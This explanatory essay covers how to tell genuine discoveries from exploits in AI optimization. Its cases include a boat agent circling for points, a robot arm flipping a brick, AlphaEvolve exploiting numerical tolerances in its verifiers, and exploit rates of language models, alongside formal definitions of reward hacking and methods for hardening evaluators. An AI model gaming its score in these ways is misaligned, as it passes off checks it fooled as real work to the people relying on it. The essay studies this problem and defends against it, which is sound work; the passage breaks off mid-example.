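# How to tell genuine discoveries from exploits in the outputs of AI optimization

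## Why the same search produces both discoveries and exploits

Many AI systems solve problems by optimization. A program produces candidate answers, something scores them, and the program then produces more answers like the ones that scored well. Such systems have found Go moves that professionals would almost never play and a new way to multiply matrices. Another learned to drive a racing boat in circles for points without finishing the race.

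The people who set an optimization task write a specification, which consists of a score, an environment, some rules and perhaps some tests. The specification may capture their intended goal well or badly. A discovery is an output that achieves the intended goal in a way nobody knew before. An exploit is an output that scores well through a gap between the specification and the intended goal. Researchers also call exploiting such a gap reward hacking or specification gaming, and have proposed formal definitions of it.

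A discovery and an exploit can be hard to tell apart at first glance, since each is a surprising output with a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, and traces both the breakthroughs and the "pathological exploits" to the same optimization process.

### Searching by score

Every search of this kind repeats a loop. It generates candidates, an evaluator (a program, model or person) gives each one a score, and the high scorers survive in some form. The task-setter's intent influences the loop only to the extent that the scores reflect it.

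In reinforcement learning, the candidates are policies, which are rules for picking an action in each situation. An agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy so that actions with high long-run reward become more frequent.

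Evolutionary program search keeps a pool of computer programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, runs and scores each copy, and returns the high scorers to the pool. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with a language model that writes the alterations. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) likens AlphaEvolve's exploration of code to the search for the best move in a game, and credits the system with the new matrix method.

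Language-model agents run a looser version of the loop. The model writes a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 programming tasks for such agents, represents this process as a tree of complete codebases. One search method tested there, AIDE, repeatedly branches from the highest-scoring codebase. Another, Linear, refines a single chain and returns the last version. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but returns the version that scored best on the visible tests. In best-of-n sampling, which is simpler still, a model writes n answers and the one the evaluator scores highest is kept. This is also a search by score, although the model learns nothing from it.

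### A Go move and a Lego brick

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. According to DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, one neural network selected moves and another predicted the winner. The program first learned from games between human experts, which supplied some 30 million positions according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It then played against versions of itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games, was scored only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, according to the same survey.

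Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some players suspected the human operator had made a mistake. Hassabis says that professional commentators also thought the move was a mistake at first, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind.

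It is not settled how much the move contributed to the win. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a commentary on the match, denies that the move won the game. It cites expert analysis that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and it notes that Lee was short of time in the last quarter. But Lee told the press that he had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to decide which moves are decisive. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also raises the question of who besides AlphaGo could now check the human commentators. The Go program KataGo later provided a partial check. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one extra exchange and then the same move. That is decent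 evidence for the move, though KataGo also learned by playing itself, so the two programs may share some blind spots.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only the finished stack earned a reward, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards for the earlier steps. Bringing the fingers to the brick earned 0.125 and grasping it earned 0.25, compared with 1 for the stack. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height above the table, because the team reasoned that a brick in the air must be in the gripper.

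*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained to grasp and stack a brick. In one version, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it. Popov and colleagues saw similar failures. One agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

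Training made high-scoring behaviour more frequent in both AlphaGo and the robot arm, and both times it led to something people had not foreseen. AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves, while the arm's algorithm set the speeds of its joints directly, but that difference does not explain why one result was brilliant and the other useless. The results differed because only AlphaGo's score measured what its developers wanted. It recorded who had won under the rules of Go, and DeepMind wanted wins. Whether Move 37 was decisive is disputed but matters little here, because a weak move would have been an error rather than an exploit. In the brick task, the score recorded the height of a surface, but the team wanted a stack.

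Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the specification rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm. Later results from Popov and colleagues support this view. With better-designed rewards and starting positions, the same learning method produced policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. Krakovna and colleagues add that how to judge the result depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can meet a stated objective may fairly count the flipped brick as a good sign.

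### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The brick reward contained a plain mistake. CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is a harder case because its scoring rule came with the game and had worked well enough for human players. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to raise this score, on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, so someone who saw only the scores could mistake it for a superhuman racer.

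Nobody could have found this gap by reading the scoring rule alone. Dharna and colleagues note that awarding points for items along a path is a reasonable way to reward following the path, as long as the items don't reappear. With the targets placed a little differently, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have circled.

The CoastRunners score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Task-setters often have to use proxies. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when an agent does this, but agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for that alone. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early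 levels and killed monsters for points.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and measures the effect in language models. Getting the true score from human judges is expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" model instead, which also supplied the labels for training a proxy model. They then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold score. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and then declines. Researchers use the term over-optimization for the stage where the gold score falls as the proxy reward rises.

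A candidate's score is S = V + E, where V is how well the candidate serves the intended goal and E is the evaluator's error. A search that keeps the candidates with the highest S favours both high V and high E. Early on, real improvements are easy to find, and V supplies most of the gain. Once they become hard to find, the candidates that still raise the score are increasingly those with a large E. If a large E also lowers V, the true value falls while the score keeps rising.

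The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, although the two methods work differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that scoring with several reward models together reduced over-optimization under both methods, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the quirks of a single evaluator.

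### What a stronger search changes

A gap between the specified objective and the intended one does no harm until a search reaches it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification to find an intricate, unwanted solution, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intended one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in four simulations: road traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and trained agents on them, varying the agents' strength mostly by changing the size of the neural network. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew stronger. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some threshold.

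One traffic simulation illustrates such a threshold. The agent controlled cars joining a highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which nothing in the smaller networks' driving had suggested would happen. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

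A good correlation between proxy and goal doesn't offer much protection either. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two rewards in most of these environments, and exploits still appeared. A proxy can track the goal across ordinary behaviour and still fail at the extremes, where a search ends up.

Their results also include cases where stronger optimization did no harm. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and did well on both rewards, though some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

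For language models the evidence is more mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that optimization pressure produces exploits, but it is only one pair of models, and the review does not infer a general effect of scale. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, with the more capable ones exploiting less. Zhao and colleagues compared agents' pass rates on visible tests, which the agents could optimize against, with their pass rates on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero. This may be partly because stronger models write fewer bugs, since an ordinary bug that makes a program fail the hidden tests widens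 the gap just as an exploit does.

These findings are easier to reconcile if "a stronger optimizer" can mean either a more capable model or a longer search. The traffic agents had only a number to optimize. A language model also has a written description of the task, and a more capable model can work out more of what the author meant. Searching longer with the same model brings no such benefit. When Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of longer runs, it did not close, and the worst cases often got worse. With the coding agent Codex, the largest gap came from Autoresearch, the method that keeps whichever version scored best on the visible tests. The absence of exploits in weaker or shorter searches is therefore poor evidence that a task's specification is sound.

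### A spectrum without a dividing line

Even when all the facts are known, whether a result is a discovery or an exploit can depend on whose goal counts. In the glucose simulation of Pan and colleagues, larger networks gave treatment that lowered a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. That is an improvement for someone who cares only about health, but it is worse for a patient who must pay for the insulin and whose goal is the lowest expected cost.

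Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the task specification was, with the flipped brick near the incorrect end and Move 37 near the correct end. They concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Placing an output on the spectrum requires judging how well the specification captured the goal, and the people who set a task often learn what they left out only when a search exploits it, as the CoastRunners team did. The steps that follow, starting with setting the criteria before anyone looks at the result, are ways to make that judgment without an objective test.

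## Setting the criteria before looking at the result

Mathematical definitions of reward hacking are a natural place to look for criteria. The two definitions below compare the proxy with a true reward, an idealized function that gives every behaviour exactly the value the designer would want it to have.

### Two formal definitions

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. Two reward functions, with expected totals J₁ and J₂, are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

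J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although two clean rooms are worth twice as much as one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot never acts at random. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 points by the proxy, while cleaning only the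 kitchen every day earns 0 but gets twice as much cleaning done.

Skalse and colleagues prove that safe, or "unhackable", proxies are just as scarce in general. Over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. A policy's expected total is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it, so each reward function points in some direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises the proxy total and lowers the true one. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. If the list of policies is finite, some non-trivial safe proxy always exists, but the task-setter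 still has to find it.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", because a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would come across that pair. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, which would get a low proxy score and a high true reward, but nobody needs to worry that training will find this behavior.

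Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a definition of hacking that fits realistic cases better. They wanted it to exclude absurd proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward. Optimizing that proxy makes things worse, but nobody would call that hacking, because the proxy was never a reasonable stand-in. They also wanted a threshold, since a search can produce mediocre results without hacking.

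A reference policy, which they call the base policy, supplies both. In a traffic task it might be a standard model of how people drive. A proxy qualifies only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, earns less of the true reward R than the base policy π₀ does:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

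Laidlaw and colleagues checked this in five settings, including the traffic and glucose simulations in which Pan and colleagues had found exploits. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained optimization of the proxy lowered the true reward below that policy's level. In the traffic simulation, the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds a proof on the same definition and describes that definition as less strict than the earlier one.

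This definition is lenient because it does not count a policy as hacking if the policy uses a loophole but still beats the base policy. A coding agent that solves a few more problems than its predecessor and fakes solutions to the rest would pass.

### Why neither definition settles a single case

Both inequalities contain the true reward. In experiments, researchers can write a true reward themselves and keep it from the agent. Outside experiments, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can access the true reward directly. Even their language-model experiment lacked one, so they used a larger reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the larger model because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

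The definitions are also about reward functions and policies, but someone with a surprising result usually has a single program, proof or circuit. Almost every proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so knowing that a score is hackable doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular output hacked it. The other definition needs a base policy, and it is unclear what that would be for a single proof.

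Laidlaw and colleagues do prove a guarantee that looks more useful. It puts a floor under the true reward of an optimized policy, using its proxy score and its distance from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Let χ² measure how far the optimized policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's, and express each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

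gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up. But χ² is large whenever the new policy does things that the base policy rarely does. Suppose r is 0.8, which indicates a good proxy, and the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up one ten-thousandth of the base policy's time. Then χ² is at least about 10,000, and the proxy has to improve by about 60 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any gain in true reward. The guarantee is therefore weakest for surprising outputs, which most need checking.

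The person judging a single output has one advantage over the search. The search needed a score it could compute quickly, thousands or millions of times. A judge can spend a week on one candidate, and can ask questions that are too vague to build into a score or take too much work to answer for every candidate.

### Five working criteria

Before anyone opens the result, the owner of the task (whoever wanted it done) can write down how to answer five questions.

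1. Does the output achieve the goal as its owner would state it on reflection?
2. Does it still do well on a better measure, one closer to the goal than the score was?
3. Is the cause of the high score the thing that the score was meant to track?
4. Does it respect the constraints that the owner took for granted and never stated?
5. Is it new?

The flipped Lego brick shows how the answers differ from the score. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller measure of stacking would have checked that the red brick's top face was above its bottom face and that the bottom face lined up with the top of the blue brick. The flipped brick fails both checks. It also fails on cause, because the reward for height was meant to track lifting, and the brick was flipped instead.

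Unlike the other questions, the question of novelty does not help identify exploits. An output that meets the goal, survives the better measure and breaks no constraint is not an exploit, even if someone had already found it. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, agents playing a repeated game legitimately rediscovered extortion strategies that human theorists had published some years earlier.

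It helps to write the answers down before seeing the output, because a striking result can change what people think they wanted. An enthusiast can adjust the goal until the output meets it, and a sceptic can add a constraint that the output breaks. A dated note lets others check whether the criteria changed after the result came in.

Unstated constraints are the hardest part of the note to write. Dharna and colleagues point out that experts leave them out because they seem too obvious to mention. One remedy is to ask the people who run the machine or play the game what they would never do, and why. Some constraints will still emerge only after the result. It is fair to count these against the result if the experts can show that they already held them.

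### The tokamak coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, for research on nuclear fusion. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) described a neural network that runs one in Lausanne, setting the voltages of all 19 control coils ten thousand times a second. The network learned in a simulator and then controlled the real machine without further training.

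In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on the same project, Tracey (2023) explains that engineers designing a conventional controller first decide which coils will control which quantity. A learned controller doesn't require that decision. Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward, which leaves the algorithm free to find its own means. They enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, by stopping the simulation when a policy crossed one. The policies learned to stay within those limits, but limits that nobody had written down had no such effect.

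Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, described the consequence in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The first successful controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, and the physicists watched "in awe because they thought it wasn't possible". It used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy, but they asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid it would eventually break something. The team retrained the agent without access to those coils, and the new controller managed the plasma without the strain.

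The original controller does well on most of the criteria. The plasma was stable in the real machine as well as in the simulator, and stability was what the reward was meant to track. The controller failed because it broke a limit that the engineers took for granted. Riedmiller says a human designer who knew the mechanical risk would never have used the coils that way, so the physicists did not invent the objection to dismiss an unwelcome surprise.

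The formal definition would not have helped them, because deciding what goes into the true reward already determines whether a result counts as hacking. If the conventional controller is the base policy, the learned controller may well count as hacking when the true reward includes wear on the machine, but probably doesn't when it covers only the plasma.

### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regular wave, normally timed by a capacitor. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports Layzell's attempt to evolve one without capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and a computer scored each physical circuit.

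The score increased with the strength of the output, how close its frequency was to the target, and how steady that frequency stayed over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds. A strong output raised the score even if it was only noise. Layzell had first tried rewarding only oscillation, but found that networks of transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance. The reward for output strength was meant to give the search a starting point, like the grasping reward in the brick task.

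Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The circuit board's tracks acted as an aerial, and the waves happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds used for scoring.

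Skalse and colleagues cite the evolved radio as a case of reward hacking, and Dharna and colleagues classify it as an exploit. The criteria lead to the same conclusion. The circuit would have been useless to someone who needed a steady 25 kHz signal. The oscilloscope, a better measure than two milliseconds of samples, exposed the problem at once. The score was meant to track oscillation by the circuit, but the signal came from a computer.

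### Libratus's overbets

In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have. Brown described its most unusual behavior, betting far more than the pot, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. With $100 in the pot, a human player might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling bold, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Opponents with the second-best possible hand spent five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing.

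Strong players had long avoided these "overbets" because they associated them with weak players, who go all in for no good reason. Someone listing unstated constraints in 2016 could easily have included the rule that a bet should be in sensible proportion to the pot.

The match was an unusually hard test because, at the end of each day, the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, which players normally see only in part. The professionals still lost, which is good evidence for the program as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the overbets contributed. The evidence for the overbets is Brown's account and what happened afterwards. Professionals left the match saying they would overbet more, and Brown reports that the practice has become much more popular in high-stakes games. If overbets had worked only because they were unfamiliar, they should have stopped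 working once everyone knew about them.

The bets worked by making opponents uncomfortable. This is legitimate in poker, because forcing an opponent into a hard decision is part of the skill that winnings are meant to measure.

### Where the criteria conflict

| Criterion | Tokamak controller | Evolved radio | Libratus's overbets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on reflection | Partly met: a stable plasma, at the machine's expense | Not met: no steady oscillation | Met: it beat top professionals |
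| Better measure | Passed on the real machine | Failed on the oscilloscope | Passed against opponents who studied its hands |
| Cause of the score | Control of the plasma | Radio waves from nearby PCs | Hard decisions for opponents |
| Unstated constraints | Broken: mechanical strain | Broken: the circuit should make its own signal | Kept: it broke only a custom |
| New | Yes, to the physicists | Yes, as a sensor | Yes, as expert play |
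| Verdict | A real finding about the coils, but an exploit as a controller | An exploit | A discovery |

The tokamak controller and Libratus both did something that experts avoided, but the experts' objection holds only for the tokamak. Poker players avoided overbets because they expected to lose money by them, and the match tested that prediction. The physicists avoided those coils because of the strain, which the reward left out, so the controller's success at holding the plasma could not show that their concern was mistaken. It therefore helps to ask experts for the reason behind each thing they would never do. A good enough result should override a rule that exists only because people think it serves the goal, but not a rule that protects something else.

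Asking what causes a result can also lead to a different verdict from the better measure. Layzell's ten genuine oscillators passed when tested with an oscilloscope, but Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how they operated. A simulation that included the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware failed to oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%. Some of the evolved oscillators worked well until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was attached, because it had become part of the circuit.

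Whether those circuits are exploits depends on the owner's goal, so the note has to state it. The circuits did produce their own oscillation, which the score was meant to track, so an incomplete explanation is no reason to reject them. But an owner who wanted an oscillator for a product would have assumed that it would work on another bench, and the soldering-iron circuit breaks that unstated constraint. Layzell wanted to know whether evolution could produce an oscillator without capacitors, and for that purpose the same circuit is a success with an odd dependency.

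Novelty is a poor guide when it conflicts with any other criterion. The radio was arguably the most original of the three outputs and the least useful for its task. Originality may even be a mild warning sign, since an output far from ordinary practice is more likely to violate a constraint that nobody thought to specify.

Some failures are also harder to repair than others. When an output breaks only an unstated constraint, the owner can state the constraint and run the search again, as the tokamak team did. Their second controller showed that good control of the plasma did not depend on the forbidden coils. When an output scores well for the wrong reason, the owner has to change how outputs are scored.

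### Intention or value

One position is that the designer's intention should decide whether a result is a discovery or an exploit. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", and worry about systems that satisfy the letter of a task while violating its spirit. The practical argument for this position is that people who set a task mean to rely on the answer, and they can't rely on a circuit that takes its signal from a PC, however ingenious it is.

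Read literally, though, that definition is too broad. Dharna and colleagues themselves say that neither expert players nor AI researchers anticipated strategies like Libratus's, and they count the overbets as a triumph. The minimal reward in the tokamak work also left room for unintended means. If we use intention as the criterion, it has to be the intention about the outcome and its limits, because the purpose of a search is to find methods nobody had in mind.

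Bird and Layzell instead judge the radio by its value. They compare it to the mammalian middle ear, whose bones evolved from jaw bones and, before that, from part of the gills of fish. Evolution built a new sense out of parts that had served another purpose. They know of only one earlier device that built a sensor in a comparable way, an electrochemical "ear" from 1958 that learned to tell two tones apart. They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to specify in advance which signals a circuit could respond to. Tighter constraints would have made the circuits easier to understand but would have ruled out novel sensors.

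Dharna and colleagues also give this view some support by citing Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely look like progress towards it. A researcher who discards every unintended result may therefore discard some that would have led to the goal.

Judging by value is unreliable because somebody can find a use for almost anything, and a goal chosen after the fact will always fit. Layzell's score measured the strength and frequency of a signal, so it can't support the claim that this circuit was a good sensor. Bird and Layzell did gather separate evidence by tracing the aerial and the very high input impedance that a receiver needs, and by noticing that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a person's hand came close. They also concede that circuits evolved this way do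 not always generalize well.

The judge can accommodate both positions by taking them in order. The judge first checks the output against the goal and limits that its owner wrote down beforehand. If it fails but someone values it for another reason, that person can propose a second evaluation with a new goal, a new measure and new evidence, which cannot include the old high score. So the radio was an exploit of the oscillator task, and it may also be a new kind of sensor.

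## Building an evaluator that leaves little to exploit

Written criteria help a person judge a finished result, but they don't affect the search, which responds only to the evaluator. If the task-setter closes a gap in the evaluator before the search begins, no one has to catch exploits of that gap later. Mathematics is a good field for studying how to close such gaps because a mathematical task usually has an exact statement, so people can identify precisely where the scoring code departs from it.

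The main example here is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search system. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

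### How AlphaEvolve puts pressure on an evaluator

Most of the 67 problems ask for an object, such as a set of points or a function, that maximizes or minimizes some number. The user writes the evaluator. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, the language model writes programs that search for these objects. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects using little compute. In generalizer mode, a program must instead produce an object for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes.

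A mathematician who writes a quick numerical check for personal use might run it on a few dozen constructions, all of them genuine attempts at the problem. In search mode, the same check may have to handle millions of candidates from programs that were kept because they scored well, for whatever reason. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of genuine solutions. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, writes in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that the system was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code, often through degenerate solutions or through code that accepted approximate solutions too readily.

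On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator integrated it numerically, estimating an area from a finite number of samples. Every time, AlphaEvolve found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. For related problems, the team later allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals, so the integrals reduce to finite sums. The overlap between a step function and a shifted copy of itself also changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so its maximum occurs at one of those shifts. A finite calculation therefore gives the exact answer, leaving no gaps between samples to exploit. Using step functions, AlphaEvolve improved several known bounds, lowering one from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

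### Distances that are almost equal

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The team's first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place.

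Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁹. Draw a circle of diameter 1, put four points on it within 10⁻¹² of each other, and put four more, equally crowded, at the opposite side. All eight lie on a circle, so they are the corners of a convex polygon. Let v be any of them, and let a and b be two points in the opposite group. Writing d for distance, the triangle inequality gives

|d(v, a) − d(v, b)| ≤ d(a, b) ≤ 10⁻¹².

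The difference is at most a thousandth of the tolerance, so the verifier counts all four opposite points as equidistant from v. The same holds for every vertex, so the polygon passes as a counterexample to Erdős's question. It isn't one, because no vertex has even three others at exactly the same distance. Points at a given distance from v lie on a circle around v, and two different circles cross at most twice.

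Verifiers have tolerances because computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits of each number and rounds off the rest. Two equal distances can therefore come out different in the last digit. Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding. If the coordinates are fractions, the squared distances are fractions too, so a program can compare them exactly and reject the crowded polygon.

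Exact arithmetic still allows a cruder exploit, which is to put four points in the same place so that their distances from v are exactly equal. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting any polygon with two vertices closer together than a minimum distance, such as 0.01. That rule would also have stopped the crowding, but with the tolerance still in place, the verifier would have accepted four well-separated points whose distances from v differed by less than 10⁻⁹. A pass amounts to a counterexample only if the verifier compares distances exactly, enforces a minimum separation, and tests convexity exactly.

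Georgiev and colleagues settled on a smoother version of the separation rule. They scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. For points 10⁻¹² apart, the divisor is 10⁻²⁴, so crowding the points together produces a terrible score instead of an excellent one. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three other vertices at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but it found none with four.

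An evaluator can safely accept a small numerical error when a theorem guarantees that the approximate solution can be turned into an exact one. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known count in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres and accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, because a simple mathematical argument can then convert the arrangement into one with no overlaps. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere that give the correct average for a whole class of polynomials, the team accepted an error below 10⁻⁸ and left the corresponding proof to future work. Those results are very good candidates, but passing the evaluator does not prove that exact solutions exist.

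### What happens between the sample points

Many problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but a program can evaluate the function at only finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues list this limitation among the exploitable flaws in their verifiers.

Suppose a verifier tests a function on the interval from 0 to 1 at x = k/1000 for every whole number k, and a candidate is

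f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(1000πx).

At each test point, the sine's argument is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and f is 0.01, which passes. Halfway between two test points, the squared sine is 1 and f falls to −0.99. Testing at twice as many points would catch this function, but a search could then find one that oscillates twice as fast.

A bound on the slope solves the problem for every function that obeys the bound. The slope of f never exceeds 1000π in either direction, and no x is further than 1/2000 from a test point. Between test points, f can therefore fall below the nearest tested value by at most

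1000π × 1/2000 = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

If the function is at least π/2 at every test point, it cannot be negative anywhere, so the verifier should require π/2 instead of 0. The candidate fails because it has only 0.01. The verifier has to compute the slope bound itself from the function's formula, because a bound supplied with the candidate could be faked.

Interval arithmetic does much the same job automatically. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. As x runs from 0 to 0.001, 1000πx runs from 0 to π, so the squared sine lies between 0 and 1, and f lies between −0.99 and 0.01. That range includes negative values, so the verifier cannot certify f on this stretch. It can either reject the function or divide the stretch into smaller pieces and try again. The ranges are sometimes wider than necessary. With x between 0 and 1, x − x gets the range −1 to 1, because the method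 treats the two x's as unrelated. The extra width can only make the verifier reject something valid.

The team used a slope bound to repair an evaluator for a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain, given its proportion of possible edges. A theorem by Alexander Razborov gives the answer as a curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could reconstruct it. The system proposed 100 graphs at a time. The evaluator plotted each graph by its edge density and triangle density, joined the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better.

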